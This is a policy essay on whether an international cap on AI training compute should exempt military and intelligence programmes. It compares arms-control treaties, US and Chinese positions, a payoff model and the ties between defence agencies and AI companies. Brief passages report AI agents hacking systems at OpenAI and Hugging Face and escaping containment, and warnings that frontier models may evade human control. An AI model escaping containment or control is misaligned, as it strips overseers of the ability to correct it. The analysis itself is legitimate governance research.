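Submarine fuel can be exempted from inspection, but the ban on weapons still applies to it. The exemption carries considerable risk, because some naval reactors run on uranium enriched enough for a bomb, and inspectors can't follow the fuel to sea. The equivalent for a training cap would be to exempt military training runs from inspection but not from the cap.

For decades no state used the paragraph. Australia, which is acquiring nuclear-powered submarines from the United States and Britain, was still negotiating an arrangement in June 2026, according to the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna. The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026) reports that South Korea asked for consultations in September. On November 18, China's ambassador objected that the agency's board and all its member states, not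 only the agency and Seoul, should decide how to monitor the South Korean fuel. The United States replied that the agency already has the authority to negotiate, according to Alaska Native News' *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (2026). Governments are still arguing about who may approve the paragraph's use more than 50 years after diplomats agreed on its wording. An equally open-ended clause in a training cap would start the same argument much sooner, because armed forces already want large models.

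The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 restricts armies more tightly. It bans chemical weapons for everyone and lists the purposes for which a state may still use toxic chemicals. Article II(9)(c) permits military purposes that don't depend on "the use of the toxic properties of chemicals as a method of warfare". An army may therefore keep poisonous rocket fuel, but not a shell that kills by poisoning. It may also make nerve agent to test masks and antidotes, but a state may hold no more than one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for all permitted purposes together. Inspectors visit the facilities that produce them.

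These permissions do little to weaken the convention because what an army may keep differs from the banned weapons in kind or quantity. Drafters of a training cap would find this hard to copy. They would have to name a military purpose that needs a very large model but not a dangerous one, before anyone knew what the model could do. If they instead set a fixed military allowance, like the convention's one tonne, an allowance small enough to be safe would itself be a training cap.

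The 1997 Kyoto Protocol limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. The Pentagon sought a blanket exemption for all military operations and training, but no other agency or White House office supported it, according to a government memo published by the National Security Archive. Governments adopted a much narrower exemption at Kyoto. Under Decision 2/CP.3, published by the UNFCCC (the UN climate convention), a country's total excludes emissions from multilateral operations under the UN Charter and from fuel sold to ships and aircraft for international transport. The fuel rule doesn't mention the military. Countries must report both kinds of emissions separately, and all other emissions from operations count towards their totals. Journalists have often described this as a large exemption for armed forces, but Burkely Hermann of the National Security Archive, quoted in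 *National security and climate change* (2022), disagrees on the basis of declassified papers.

Even the Pentagon's version of the exemption would have made little difference to the climate. Military operations and training produced 0.8 percent of US carbon emissions, according to another memo in the National Security Archive's collection. Exempting a small share of emissions does little harm because the damage depends on the total, but a single exempt training run could produce a dangerous model.

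The military exemption also failed to bring the United States into the Kyoto Protocol. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, mainly because senators objected to the cost and to the lack of limits on developing countries. An exemption can therefore remove one objection to a treaty without persuading a government to join. The 2015 Paris Agreement then dropped the exemption, according to The New Republic's *The U.S. Military Loses Its Emissions Exemption in the Paris Climate Deal*.

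### The landmine ban and Korea

The United States asked for a military exemption from the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, and the other governments refused. It had joined the Canadian-led negotiations late, announcing on August 18 that it would attend the final round in Oslo. Leklem, in *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty*, reported that the United States would propose an exception for stockpiling and using mines on the Korean peninsula.

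Clinton (1997), in *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters*, argued that mines in Korea would slow a North Korean attack until reinforcements arrived. A North Korean army of one million stood 27 miles from Seoul, facing 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies. The mines lay in a marked zone without villages, so he didn't think they added to the harm that the treaty was meant to prevent. He said this on September 17, after the Joint Chiefs had changed their position three times to help reach a deal. He now presented Korea as part of a request for a transition period, which would have lasted nine years according to The Irish Times' *US refuses to sign landmine ban treaty*. The United States also wanted to keep a type of anti-tank mine that the treaty would have banned.

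Supporters of the land mine ban objected to opening loopholes in it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire*, analysts thought the drafters also refused the exemption because they were reluctant to allow expensive, sophisticated mines made mainly in the United States while forbidding poor countries the cheap ones they could make themselves. In Oslo, 89 countries adopted the treaty without the United States. Article 19 rules out reservations, so no country could make its own exception when joining.

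In 2014 the Obama administration still adopted the treaty's rules everywhere except on the Korean peninsula, according to Stimson's *US announces important new landmines policy*. This was roughly the exemption the United States had once requested, but it was now part of a national policy, which later presidents could and did change.

Supporters of the landmine treaty could refuse the United States an exemption because the ban was useful even without American participation. A country that clears its minefields protects its own people, whether or not American troops use mines in Korea. A training cap would achieve far less without the United States or China, where most frontier developers are, so either country could credibly threaten to stay out unless it got an exemption.

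A ban without exemptions can also lose members when they feel threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. An exception for border defences might have kept them in, but it would have allowed the kind of mine-laying the treaty was meant to end.

### When the civilian side was the loophole

The danger in the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty came from its exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions. As the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans* recounts, the Nixon administration negotiated the treaty with the Soviet Union. It prohibited underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons. Both countries had experimented with nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, such as digging canals and releasing gas from rock. Article III exempted these explosions and committed the two governments to negotiate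 a separate agreement on them as soon as possible.

Peaceful nuclear explosions also needed a limit, because a nuclear device for excavation works in the same way as a warhead. Otherwise, a government could have set off a 500-kiloton device, called it engineering, and used the results to design a 500-kiloton weapon. India showed how flexible the label was in May 1974, when it described its first nuclear test as peaceful.

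The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 applied the same limit of 150 kilotons to each civilian explosion. Since digging a canal takes a row of charges, the parties could set off a group with a combined yield of up to 1.5 megatons if the other side could identify each explosion and measure its yield. The other side could send observers to the site when the combined yield exceeded 150 kilotons. Neither party could leave this treaty while the treaty on weapons tests remained in force. Both treaties took effect only in 1990, after the parties had agreed on better verification, but both governments said they would respect the limit until then.

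A training cap with a military exemption would have the same problem in reverse, since developers could label forbidden civilian training as military. The negotiators of 1976 solved the original problem by setting the same limit for each explosion, whatever its purpose. That was fairly easy because nuclear excavation had poor commercial prospects and the United States had already stopped its experiments. A defence ministry that accepted the civilian limit on AI training would give up much more.

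| Treaty | Activity limited | Exemption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Size and number of large warships | None on security grounds | Lapsed in 1936 after Japan gave notice |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Nuclear explosions | Underground explosions | Less fallout, but testing continued underground |
| Standard safeguards agreement (1972) | Nuclear material in states without nuclear weapons | No inspection during military uses other than weapons | Unused for decades; now in dispute |
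| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Biological weapons | Protective and peaceful work | No inspections; the Soviet Union cheated |
| Test treaties of 1974 and 1976 | Underground explosions above 150 kilotons | Peaceful explosions, until the second treaty | One limit per explosion for both purposes |
| START and New START (1991, 2010) | Nuclear missiles, bombers and warheads | None on security grounds | Large cuts; New START expired in 2026 |
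| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Chemical weapons | Military uses that don't rely on toxicity; protective work | Parties had destroyed all declared stocks by 2023 |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Anti-personnel mines | A few mines for training in clearance; none for Korea | The United States stayed out |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Greenhouse gas emissions | UN operations and international transport fuel | The United States never ratified |

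### What made limits on armed forces acceptable?

States give up weapons most readily when the weapons are of little use to them. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) points out that nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, yet states have banned chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones because nuclear weapons are more useful to them. Biological weapons fit the pattern. The United States already had a nuclear deterrent when President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed.

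Many armed forces expect AI to transform war, which makes it harder for states to agree on limits. But Lamberth and Scharre find that states sometimes accept limits more easily on a technology their forces don't yet rely on, which is an argument for agreeing on a cap early.

The superpowers limited long-range nuclear missiles even though the weapons were extremely valuable. One reason was that the two sides were roughly equal. Under a common limit, equal rivals each give up about as much as the other, and neither has to give up a victory it expects. Talks on these limits began in 1969, when the Soviet Union had nearly caught up with the United States. Daley doubts that AI offers the same basis for restraint. If a large enough lead in frontier AI brings a lasting and decisive advantage, the leader has no incentive to accept even monitoring, let alone a cap.

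Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months. Whether that counts as parity depends on how AI develops. If progress stays steady, seven months may amount to about one generation of models, and China's nuclear weapons would still deter an attack. If AI greatly accelerates AI research, the gap could widen before China can respond, and the United States might refuse to stop.

States have accepted arms limits without exact parity. The Washington treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain, and it lasted more than a decade, although resentment of the ratio contributed to Japan's departure. An equal training cap for every country would look fairer, but the country with the better algorithms would still be able to train more capable models under it.

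The parity argument also holds only if winning the race is worth something. A government that expected the winner to lose control of its own model would have a reason to accept a cap even while it was ahead. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, reasoned similarly about nuclear tests. He saw some risk in the American position on inspections, but thought a world where every nation was free to test would be riskier for the United States.

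Arms controllers have also preferred to limit things they can count. Satellite images can show missile silos, bombers and submarines in port. According to Lamberth and Scharre, several Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missile, nuclear-armed or not, because outsiders can't easily see what a missile carries. A cap based on computation follows the same logic, but exempting training runs because of their purpose would abandon it.

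Inspectors can count AI chips too, but a chip is harder to judge than a missile because most chips do lawful work. Cheating would also take few chips. A developer with 2,500 H100s running at 40 percent of full speed could reach a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP in just under four months, and a large data centre has many times that number. A count of chips would have to be nearly complete, and include military ones, because a single hidden training run might defeat the purpose of a cap. Missile counts leave more room for error, since one hidden missile barely changes the balance between countries with hundreds each.

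States have become more willing to accept inspectors since 1963. New START allowed the United States and Russia to each inspect the other's nuclear bases 18 times a year, many more than the seven inspections that Khrushchev refused. By then both countries had forces large and varied enough to survive an attack, so letting an inspector see one base did little harm.

States may find AI inspections harder to tolerate than warhead counts, because an inspector who learns how a rival trains its models may bring home a method that can be used immediately. Daley suggests limiting what inspectors see, for example with chips that can prove how they have been used without revealing training details. He also warns that better AI tools could extract more secrets from the same records. Whether such methods could work inside secret facilities is a separate technical question.

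The number of countries involved also matters. The United States and the Soviet Union could settle most nuclear limits between themselves, which Lamberth and Scharre consider a major reason those limits succeeded. Two countries lead in frontier AI today, which makes a cap more like those agreements than like the landmine ban. This may change, because better training methods reduce the number of chips a newcomer needs. Finke recommends a withdrawal clause largely because a country outside the agreement might catch up, and would omit the clause if no such country existed.

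## Would the United States and China accept a cap that binds their defence and intelligence programmes?

Neither government has publicly proposed an international training cap, so outsiders have to infer their positions from their policies and interests. On current policy, the United States would almost certainly refuse a cap that covered its defence and intelligence programmes. China's response is harder to predict, because party journals warn about loss of control but propose no limits on the army's programmes. In the autumn of 2026 the two governments reached two understandings on AI, neither of which restricts training.

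### American policy treats military AI as a race

In an AI strategy dated January 9, 2026, for the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He expected military AI to be a race for the foreseeable future and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to act as its operators intend, so Hegseth was accepting some of the loss-of-control risk that a cap would address. But he was discussing how quickly to deploy models and may not have been thinking about training much larger ones.

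Most of the strategy concerns models that companies have already trained. Hegseth wants the military to be using the newest ones within 30 days of their public release, and three million civilian and military staff to have access to leading models at every classification level. He also promises technical standards for new secure data centres and heavy spending on computing, much of it through partnerships with companies. Some projects appear only in classified annexes, so outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon plans large training runs of its own.

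This reliance on companies affects which exemption the United States would want. If a cap stopped companies from training larger models and exempted only the government's own laboratories, the Pentagon would lose its source of new models. It would have to hire the companies' engineers or press for an exemption that covers contractors, and such an exemption would encourage displacement.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced Biden's rules in June, extends the same approach to the intelligence agencies. Trump's stated aim is "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. Agencies should normally adapt commercial or open-source AI, but they may develop their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. Trump also asked for a plan, within 90 days, to give the agencies enough computing power, including advanced,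 high-security AI facilities. An exempt programme could use such facilities to train models as well as run them.

The June memorandum requires agencies to use AI systems that are "controllable", meaning that people can monitor them and correct them as needed, and to prioritise research on control. But the policy treats control as something agencies can engineer and test for, and supporters of a cap doubt that anyone can do this reliably for models above a certain size.

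Trump also wants no outsider to have power over military AI. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can disable a system that troops depend on, or alter it without the government's approval. Three months earlier, the Pentagon had formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its bans on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, according to The News International's *US plans to accelerate development and use of AI for national security* (2026). A government that rejects a supplier's limits is unlikely to welcome limits enforced by foreign inspectors, though the comparison is inexact because a supplier's terms restrain only the American side, while a treaty would also restrain China.

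American attitudes can also shift quickly. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). But Anthropic's Mythos, a model highly skilled at cyberattack and defence, seems to have frightened his officials into opening talks with China about AI safeguards, as ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes.

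### Should the United States widen its lead before negotiating?

*The AI accord leaves weapons out*, a newspaper column (Mahmood, 2026), describes why some in Washington want an AI agreement with China, but not yet. By some estimates, American laboratories are six to twelve months ahead. If the United States closed the gaps in its export controls on AI chips, the lead could grow to as much as two years. Beijing might then prefer signing soon to signing a more lopsided deal later.

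The administration has taken some of these steps but hasn't tied them to a future treaty. On November 16 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side in AI talks with China, believes Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind.

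A country might plausibly accept limits once it saw that it could not win. But American companies would keep training larger models while the lead grew, so the cap might come too late to prevent the models it was aimed at. A longer lead would also give the United States more to lose by stopping. Rivals have limited their arms most readily when they were roughly equal, so by the time the lead was long enough to make China willing to sign, the United States might no longer be willing.

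### What Chinese officials and journals say

The strongest Chinese warning came in November from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan warned that in an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, they could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. The article added that AI risks cross borders and that no country can handle them alone.

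This is close to the argument for a full-coverage cap, but the essay treats military AI as a separate problem. Its warnings there are about autonomous weapons, command systems that leave less time for decisions, and algorithmic errors that could escalate a conflict. A reader could accept both warnings and still think the army can safely train a frontier model as long as officers make the decisions in battle.

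Other Chinese sources show similar concerns. The government's AI safety framework of September 2025 mentions AI that copies itself beyond human control. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called in April 2025 for the two countries to address "the existential risks of AI" together, as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts have also covered loss of control, according to CISS, Tsinghua's security research centre. Mahmood reports that China's top spy chief sees AI as a serious threat to the party's rule. That fear could make Beijing more willing to accept a cap, but it could also make the security services want the most capable models for themselves.

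China's proposals for what to do first are better evidence of its intentions than its speeches. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive*, an Australian commentary, notes that Xi "said all the right words" in a July speech on AI governance and that China has never lacked rhetoric. Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), a follow-up to Qing Yuan's essay, recommends starting with low-sensitivity subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. It suggests long-term dialogue on limits for autonomous weapons, so inspections of military laboratories would come very late in such a sequence.

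The same article defends each country's right to choose how it regulates AI. It also objects to stretching the idea of national security and placing one country's security above another's. That objection is presumably aimed at American export controls, but it would embarrass a Chinese negotiator who asked for a broad national security exemption.

### Who could bind the Chinese army?

China's Central Military Commission makes the rules for the country's armed forces, so if China carried out a training cap only through its internet or industry regulator, the cap wouldn't apply to an army laboratory until the commission issued its own order.

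Xi could easily give that order, because he leads both the party and the commission. Foreign governments would find it much harder to confirm that the commission had given the order and that officers were obeying it. A treaty would therefore have to name the armed forces and intelligence services and provide a way to check their compliance.

In the United States the difficulty is political. The president could order the armed forces to stop a training run, but a formal treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. A president could avoid that vote by making an executive agreement, but a successor could abandon it more easily than a treaty.

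### Positions at the United Nations

Both countries have been willing to discuss military AI at the UN, and both voted for the General Assembly's non-binding December 2024 resolution on the subject. In the 2018 talks on autonomous weapons, China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. A cap that let armies train AI freely and restricted only how they used the resulting models would make the same distinction between use and development.

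China has also declined weaker commitments. *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) points out that it refused to sign a non-binding blueprint from an international conference on responsible military AI. But China wants the UN to have a leading role in governing AI generally. At the Global Dialogue in July, governments, companies and academics agreed that governance should be adaptable and that countries need to cooperate on technical work, according to *全球亟须加快完善人工智能治理体系* (Zhang, 2026). That forum is not allowed to discuss military AI, so China can support strong global rules there without accepting any for its army.

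### The September channel and the Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and they expect to meet again in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In Washington they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, and they scheduled an AI dialogue for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

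If an AI agent escaped from a laboratory in one country and attacked computers in the other, for example, the first government could use the channel to explain what had happened before the second mistook it for a deliberate attack. If both governments had signed a cap, they could also use the channel to ask about a suspicious data centre. But the published terms don't require either side to disclose or limit its training runs.

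Before the talks, the China analyst Paul Triolo expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. A cap would require agreement on such terms and on how to measure computation.

The Shenzhen understanding is about military decisions. The day after the November 19 meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved. In the broader of his two versions, humans should always take part in any military decision that AI makes. In the narrower one, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The difference matters a great deal for AI that selects individual targets within an operation a general has already approved. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep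 humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

Even the broader version limits only how armed forces use AI. The Chinese army or the Pentagon could train a model with 10²⁸ FLOP and have it plan an entire war, so long as a person decided whether to carry out the plan. Such a model could escape its operators while they were training or testing it, before anyone used it for a military decision.

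The understanding probably required little change from either side. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had already agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Pentagon policy had long required human judgement over the use of force. Still, the two countries' leaders have now discussed AI in military operations generally, so the subject is open to diplomacy.

Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition. In the same interview he argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. His position lets the two countries restrict how they use AI while they compete to make it more capable, whereas a full-coverage cap would limit that competition.

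### What would each side gain from an exemption?

A simple model shows when two states would prefer mutual exemptions to a full-coverage cap. The states are equally strong, and each can run one military training programme above the cap. All the numbers are invented.

A programme gives its owner a military benefit of 1, whatever the rival does. If only one state has a programme, that state gains a further advantage of 4 and the rival loses 4. A state that secretly violates the cap faces an expected penalty of 1, which is the chance of exposure multiplied by the loss it would suffer if exposed. Each programme has a probability *p* of causing loss of control, in which case each state would lose 100, no matter whose laboratory it began in. Each programme therefore carries an expected loss of 100*p* for each state.

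| What the two states do | Payoff to each if *p* = 0.2% | Payoff to each if *p* = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep a full-coverage cap | 0 | 0 |
| Both use military exemptions | 0.6 | −3 |
| One secretly violates the cap | Violator 3.8, rival −4.2 | Violator 2, rival −6 |
| Both secretly violate the cap | −0.4 | −4 |

When both states use exemptions, each gains 4 from its own programme and loses 4 to its rival's. One programme may turn out better, but equally matched states can't know in advance whose, so on average neither gains on the other. Each is left with a military benefit of 1, minus the danger from two programmes. Mutual exemptions are better than a full-coverage cap if *p* is below 0.5 percent and worse if it is above.

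Governments might still ask for exemptions, partly because capable models are useful to their armed forces even if their main rival has equally good ones. A ministry can use them to repair its software, sort intelligence or fight an insurgent group. If a state valued these uses at 5 instead of 1, it would prefer mutual exemptions until *p* reached 2.5 percent.

A state that is ahead also hopes to stay ahead. Suppose the American programme would give the United States a net advantage of 2, at China's expense. With *p* at 0.2 percent, mutual exemptions are worth 2.6 to the United States and −1.4 to China, so China should refuse them and insist on a full-coverage cap. In reality, both may ask for exemptions because each may expect its own programme to win. With *p* at 2 percent, the payoffs fall to −1 and −5, so even the United States does better under a full-coverage cap.

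The leading country could also refuse to sign anything. A cap on companies would reduce the United States' commercial lead whether or not its armed forces were exempt, and the table omits this loss.

Distrust can lead even a government that takes the danger seriously to demand exemptions. With *p* at 2 percent, a state that keeps the cap gets −6 if its rival cheats. If it thinks cheating is more likely than not, it expects a result worse than −3 and would rather exempt both armies. Each side has reasons for suspicion. A White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Before the September summit, Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper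 hand. Qing Yuan blames export controls and the politicisation of technology for the lack of trust that blocks cooperation on military AI.

### When does fear of losing control change the choice?

As *p* rises from 0.2 to 2 percent, both states come to prefer the full-coverage cap to mutual exemptions. Each still has a reason to cheat, because a state that cheats secretly gets 2, while one that complies gets at most 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both comply. The expected penalty would have to rise from 1 to more than 3 to remove the incentive to cheat, so at this value of *p* the cap depends on good inspection.

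Above 4 percent, a state would keep the cap even with the original penalty and even if it believed its rival was cheating, because a second programme would add more danger than benefit. The exact percentages apply only to this example, but the pattern should hold more generally. A moderate fear of losing control is enough to make governments want a full-coverage cap, though they would need a much stronger fear to keep one without inspection.

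This works only if a government believes that its own laboratories could lose control. If its generals think that only the rival's engineers are careless, they will count only the danger from the rival's programme. With *p* at 2 percent, cheating alone would then seem worth 4 instead of 2. No increase in *p* would remove the temptation, because the generals would never apply it to their own programme. American policy is vulnerable to this error because it calls for agencies to make their own systems controllable. *Qiushi*'s warning is about frontier models in general, and it doesn't show that Chinese commanders apply it to the army's models.

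Whether a government would accept such a cap also depends on which dangers it worries about. *Framing AI as a Race Is Strategically Counterproductive for Global Risk Governance* (Xiao, 2026) lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and misuse by non-state actors as the main global risks. A government that worries mostly about terrorists and criminals may see little danger in a closely guarded military model. It could support both a strict cap on companies and an exemption for its army without contradicting itself.

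### The case against any treaty

McBride and Thierer oppose any binding international limits on AI. They argue that countries cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake, and that no AI safety agreement will ever bind illiberal states. Under such limits, they argue, the United States would slow down while its rivals caught up or overtook it, and would lose a military advantage and the benefits of AI for science, medicine and government.

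Comparing how easily each country could keep a violation secret strengthens their case. A large secret training run in the United States would need money from Congress and hundreds of people who might talk to a journalist. A Chinese programme would face less scrutiny. If the expected penalty in the example were 5 for the United States and 1 for China, the United States would comply with the cap and China would break it, at either value of *p*.

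McBride and Thierer also doubt that inspection could correct this. Nuclear weapons need parts that are scarce, expensive or hard to move, while the resources needed to train AI are becoming easier to obtain. Monitors would probably need deep access to models, data and proprietary code, which companies and governments are unlikely to grant. Countries also disagree about what "safe" or "aligned" AI means.

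The last objection is weak against a training cap, because a cap sets a number and does not define those words. American and Chinese thresholds for the most powerful systems are converging on roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*. These thresholds only trigger regulation, but they suggest the two governments could at least negotiate in the same unit.

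A cap based on computation also requires less access to a model's contents than the monitoring McBride and Thierer have in mind. China also has relatively few chips to hide. Mahmood estimates that it produces about 4 percent as much AI computing power as the United States, and says that most of its computing power comes from smuggled or remotely accessed American chips. A huge secret training run would use a noticeable share of that supply. However, foreign governments are least likely to have counted the smuggled chips. The shortage is a reason to negotiate before Chinese production grows, but it doesn't guarantee that inspectors would catch a violation.

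The deepest disagreement is over whether winning the race would keep the United States safe, because the winner might lose control of its own model. In January 2025, McBride and Thierer regarded the fears behind AI treaties as overblown. In 2026, according to Mahmood, AI agents hacked systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and effectively escaped containment. People regained control, so the incident doesn't prove that a permanent loss of control is likely, but it makes the danger harder to treat as hypothetical.

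People who fear that China would cheat have little reason to want military exemptions, because an exemption would let China do legally what they expect it to do in secret. If inspectors can't detect secret military training, it is consistent for them to reject the whole treaty, but otherwise their fear is a reason to support a cap with no exemptions.

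## Can military training be told apart from civilian training?

A government that wants to exempt military training from a cap has to define which training is military. This is hard for frontier models because companies train them for the general market and adapt them for armed forces afterwards. Military and civilian training differ mainly at the end, when a company may add classified data or make the model refuse fewer requests. By then the company has usually done most of the computation.

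### Who trains the models that armed forces use?

In the United States, private companies develop AI for the military. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of paperwork from these deals, which the outlet sued to obtain. The companies agreed to build prototypes for work ranging from logistics to "warfighting". The Pentagon can give them test data and briefings on its missions, and in return the companies tell it how they expect frontier models to develop.

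The contracts also provide for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, which suggests adapting models the companies already have. The Intercept's reporting does not show the Pentagon paying to train a new frontier model from scratch, but the government redacted its descriptions of items it later added to the contracts.

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced that eight companies would put their technology on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Warren (2026) complained that Congress had received almost no details of the contracts. She also asked why he had chosen Reflection, which hadn't yet released a model to the public. Outsiders can't easily look up such deals because, as Poulson explains, the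 Pentagon favours a type of contract for AI work that is exempt from the public spending database.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out some of the contract's terms. The department may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI runs the models in the cloud, controls the safety software around them and sends engineers with security clearances to help. It does not supply versions without safety training, and intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. On this account, soldiers use something close to the commercial product. But the Pentagon wanted a model that differed more from it. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a contract document that asked for a special version with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the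 wording.

Anthropic built separate versions of Claude for government use, called Claude Gov. The Pentagon has used them since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Their usage terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The commercial version behaves differently. In 2025, it refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A developer can create such differences late in training, so an inspector who watched the chips during pretraining would not see them.

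The Pentagon also plans to let companies train models on classified data, which models could previously read but not learn from. Under the plan, reported in March 2026, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need a security clearance to see it, according to The Decoder. The resulting models would be separate versions for military use (Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*). Anyone who saw the data would know that the training was military, but the Pentagon would be least willing to show it to foreign inspectors.

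Less is known about China, but its army also builds on civilian models. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists ChatBIT, a command tool that the army has demonstrated. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the army's Academy of Military Science had built it from Llama, a model that Meta gives away. In 2025 Reuters found about a dozen army tenders that mentioned DeepSeek.

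*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines 2,857 AI-related contracts that the Chinese army awarded in 2023 and 2024. State defence companies and research institutes were the leading winners, but most of the organisations that won more than one contract reported no state ownership. There is no public evidence that the army has pretrained a frontier model itself, though a secret programme would be unlikely to advertise for bids.

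### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on military use of Claude. The company gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Hegseth told its executives that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on directing industry for national defence, to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

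He chose the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. A month later a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

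The threat to use the Defense Production Act matters for a training cap because the law might allow a ministry to order an exempt training run from an unwilling company. No court has decided whether it does.

By September, the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work from Claude to other models, its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He claimed that soldiers liked the newer ChatGPT better and found Grok much faster. If an army can replace one company's general-purpose model with another's within months, probably little in either model is specifically military.

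### Who owns the computers?

Companies own most large AI computers as well as the models. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz and colleagues (2025) collected public information on about 500 large clusters. Companies' share of the clusters' total computing power rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, and governments and universities held most of the rest. About 75 percent of the total was in the United States and 15 percent in China. The dataset covers perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity, and a secret military cluster would not appear in it.

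El Capitan, the most powerful government machine in the dataset, had 22 percent of the computing power of xAI's Colossus cluster in March 2025. It belongs to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which uses it mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. El Capitan has about 44,500 chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 at the arithmetic used in training. At 40 percent of full speed, they would reach a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a week and 10²⁶ FLOP in just over two months. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the size that Sacks associated with leading models, would take nearly two years. If it interrupted the weapons work, the US government could therefore use a machine it already owns to exceed a low cap, but not to match the companies' largest runs.

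Government and company computing are also mixing. In 2025 OpenAI installed one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. That October the US Department of Energy announced a partnership with Nvidia and Oracle to build Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, at Argonne National Laboratory. If a rule treated government and company computers differently, its drafters would have to decide how to classify Solstice.

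### Why similar and intertwined technologies are hard to limit

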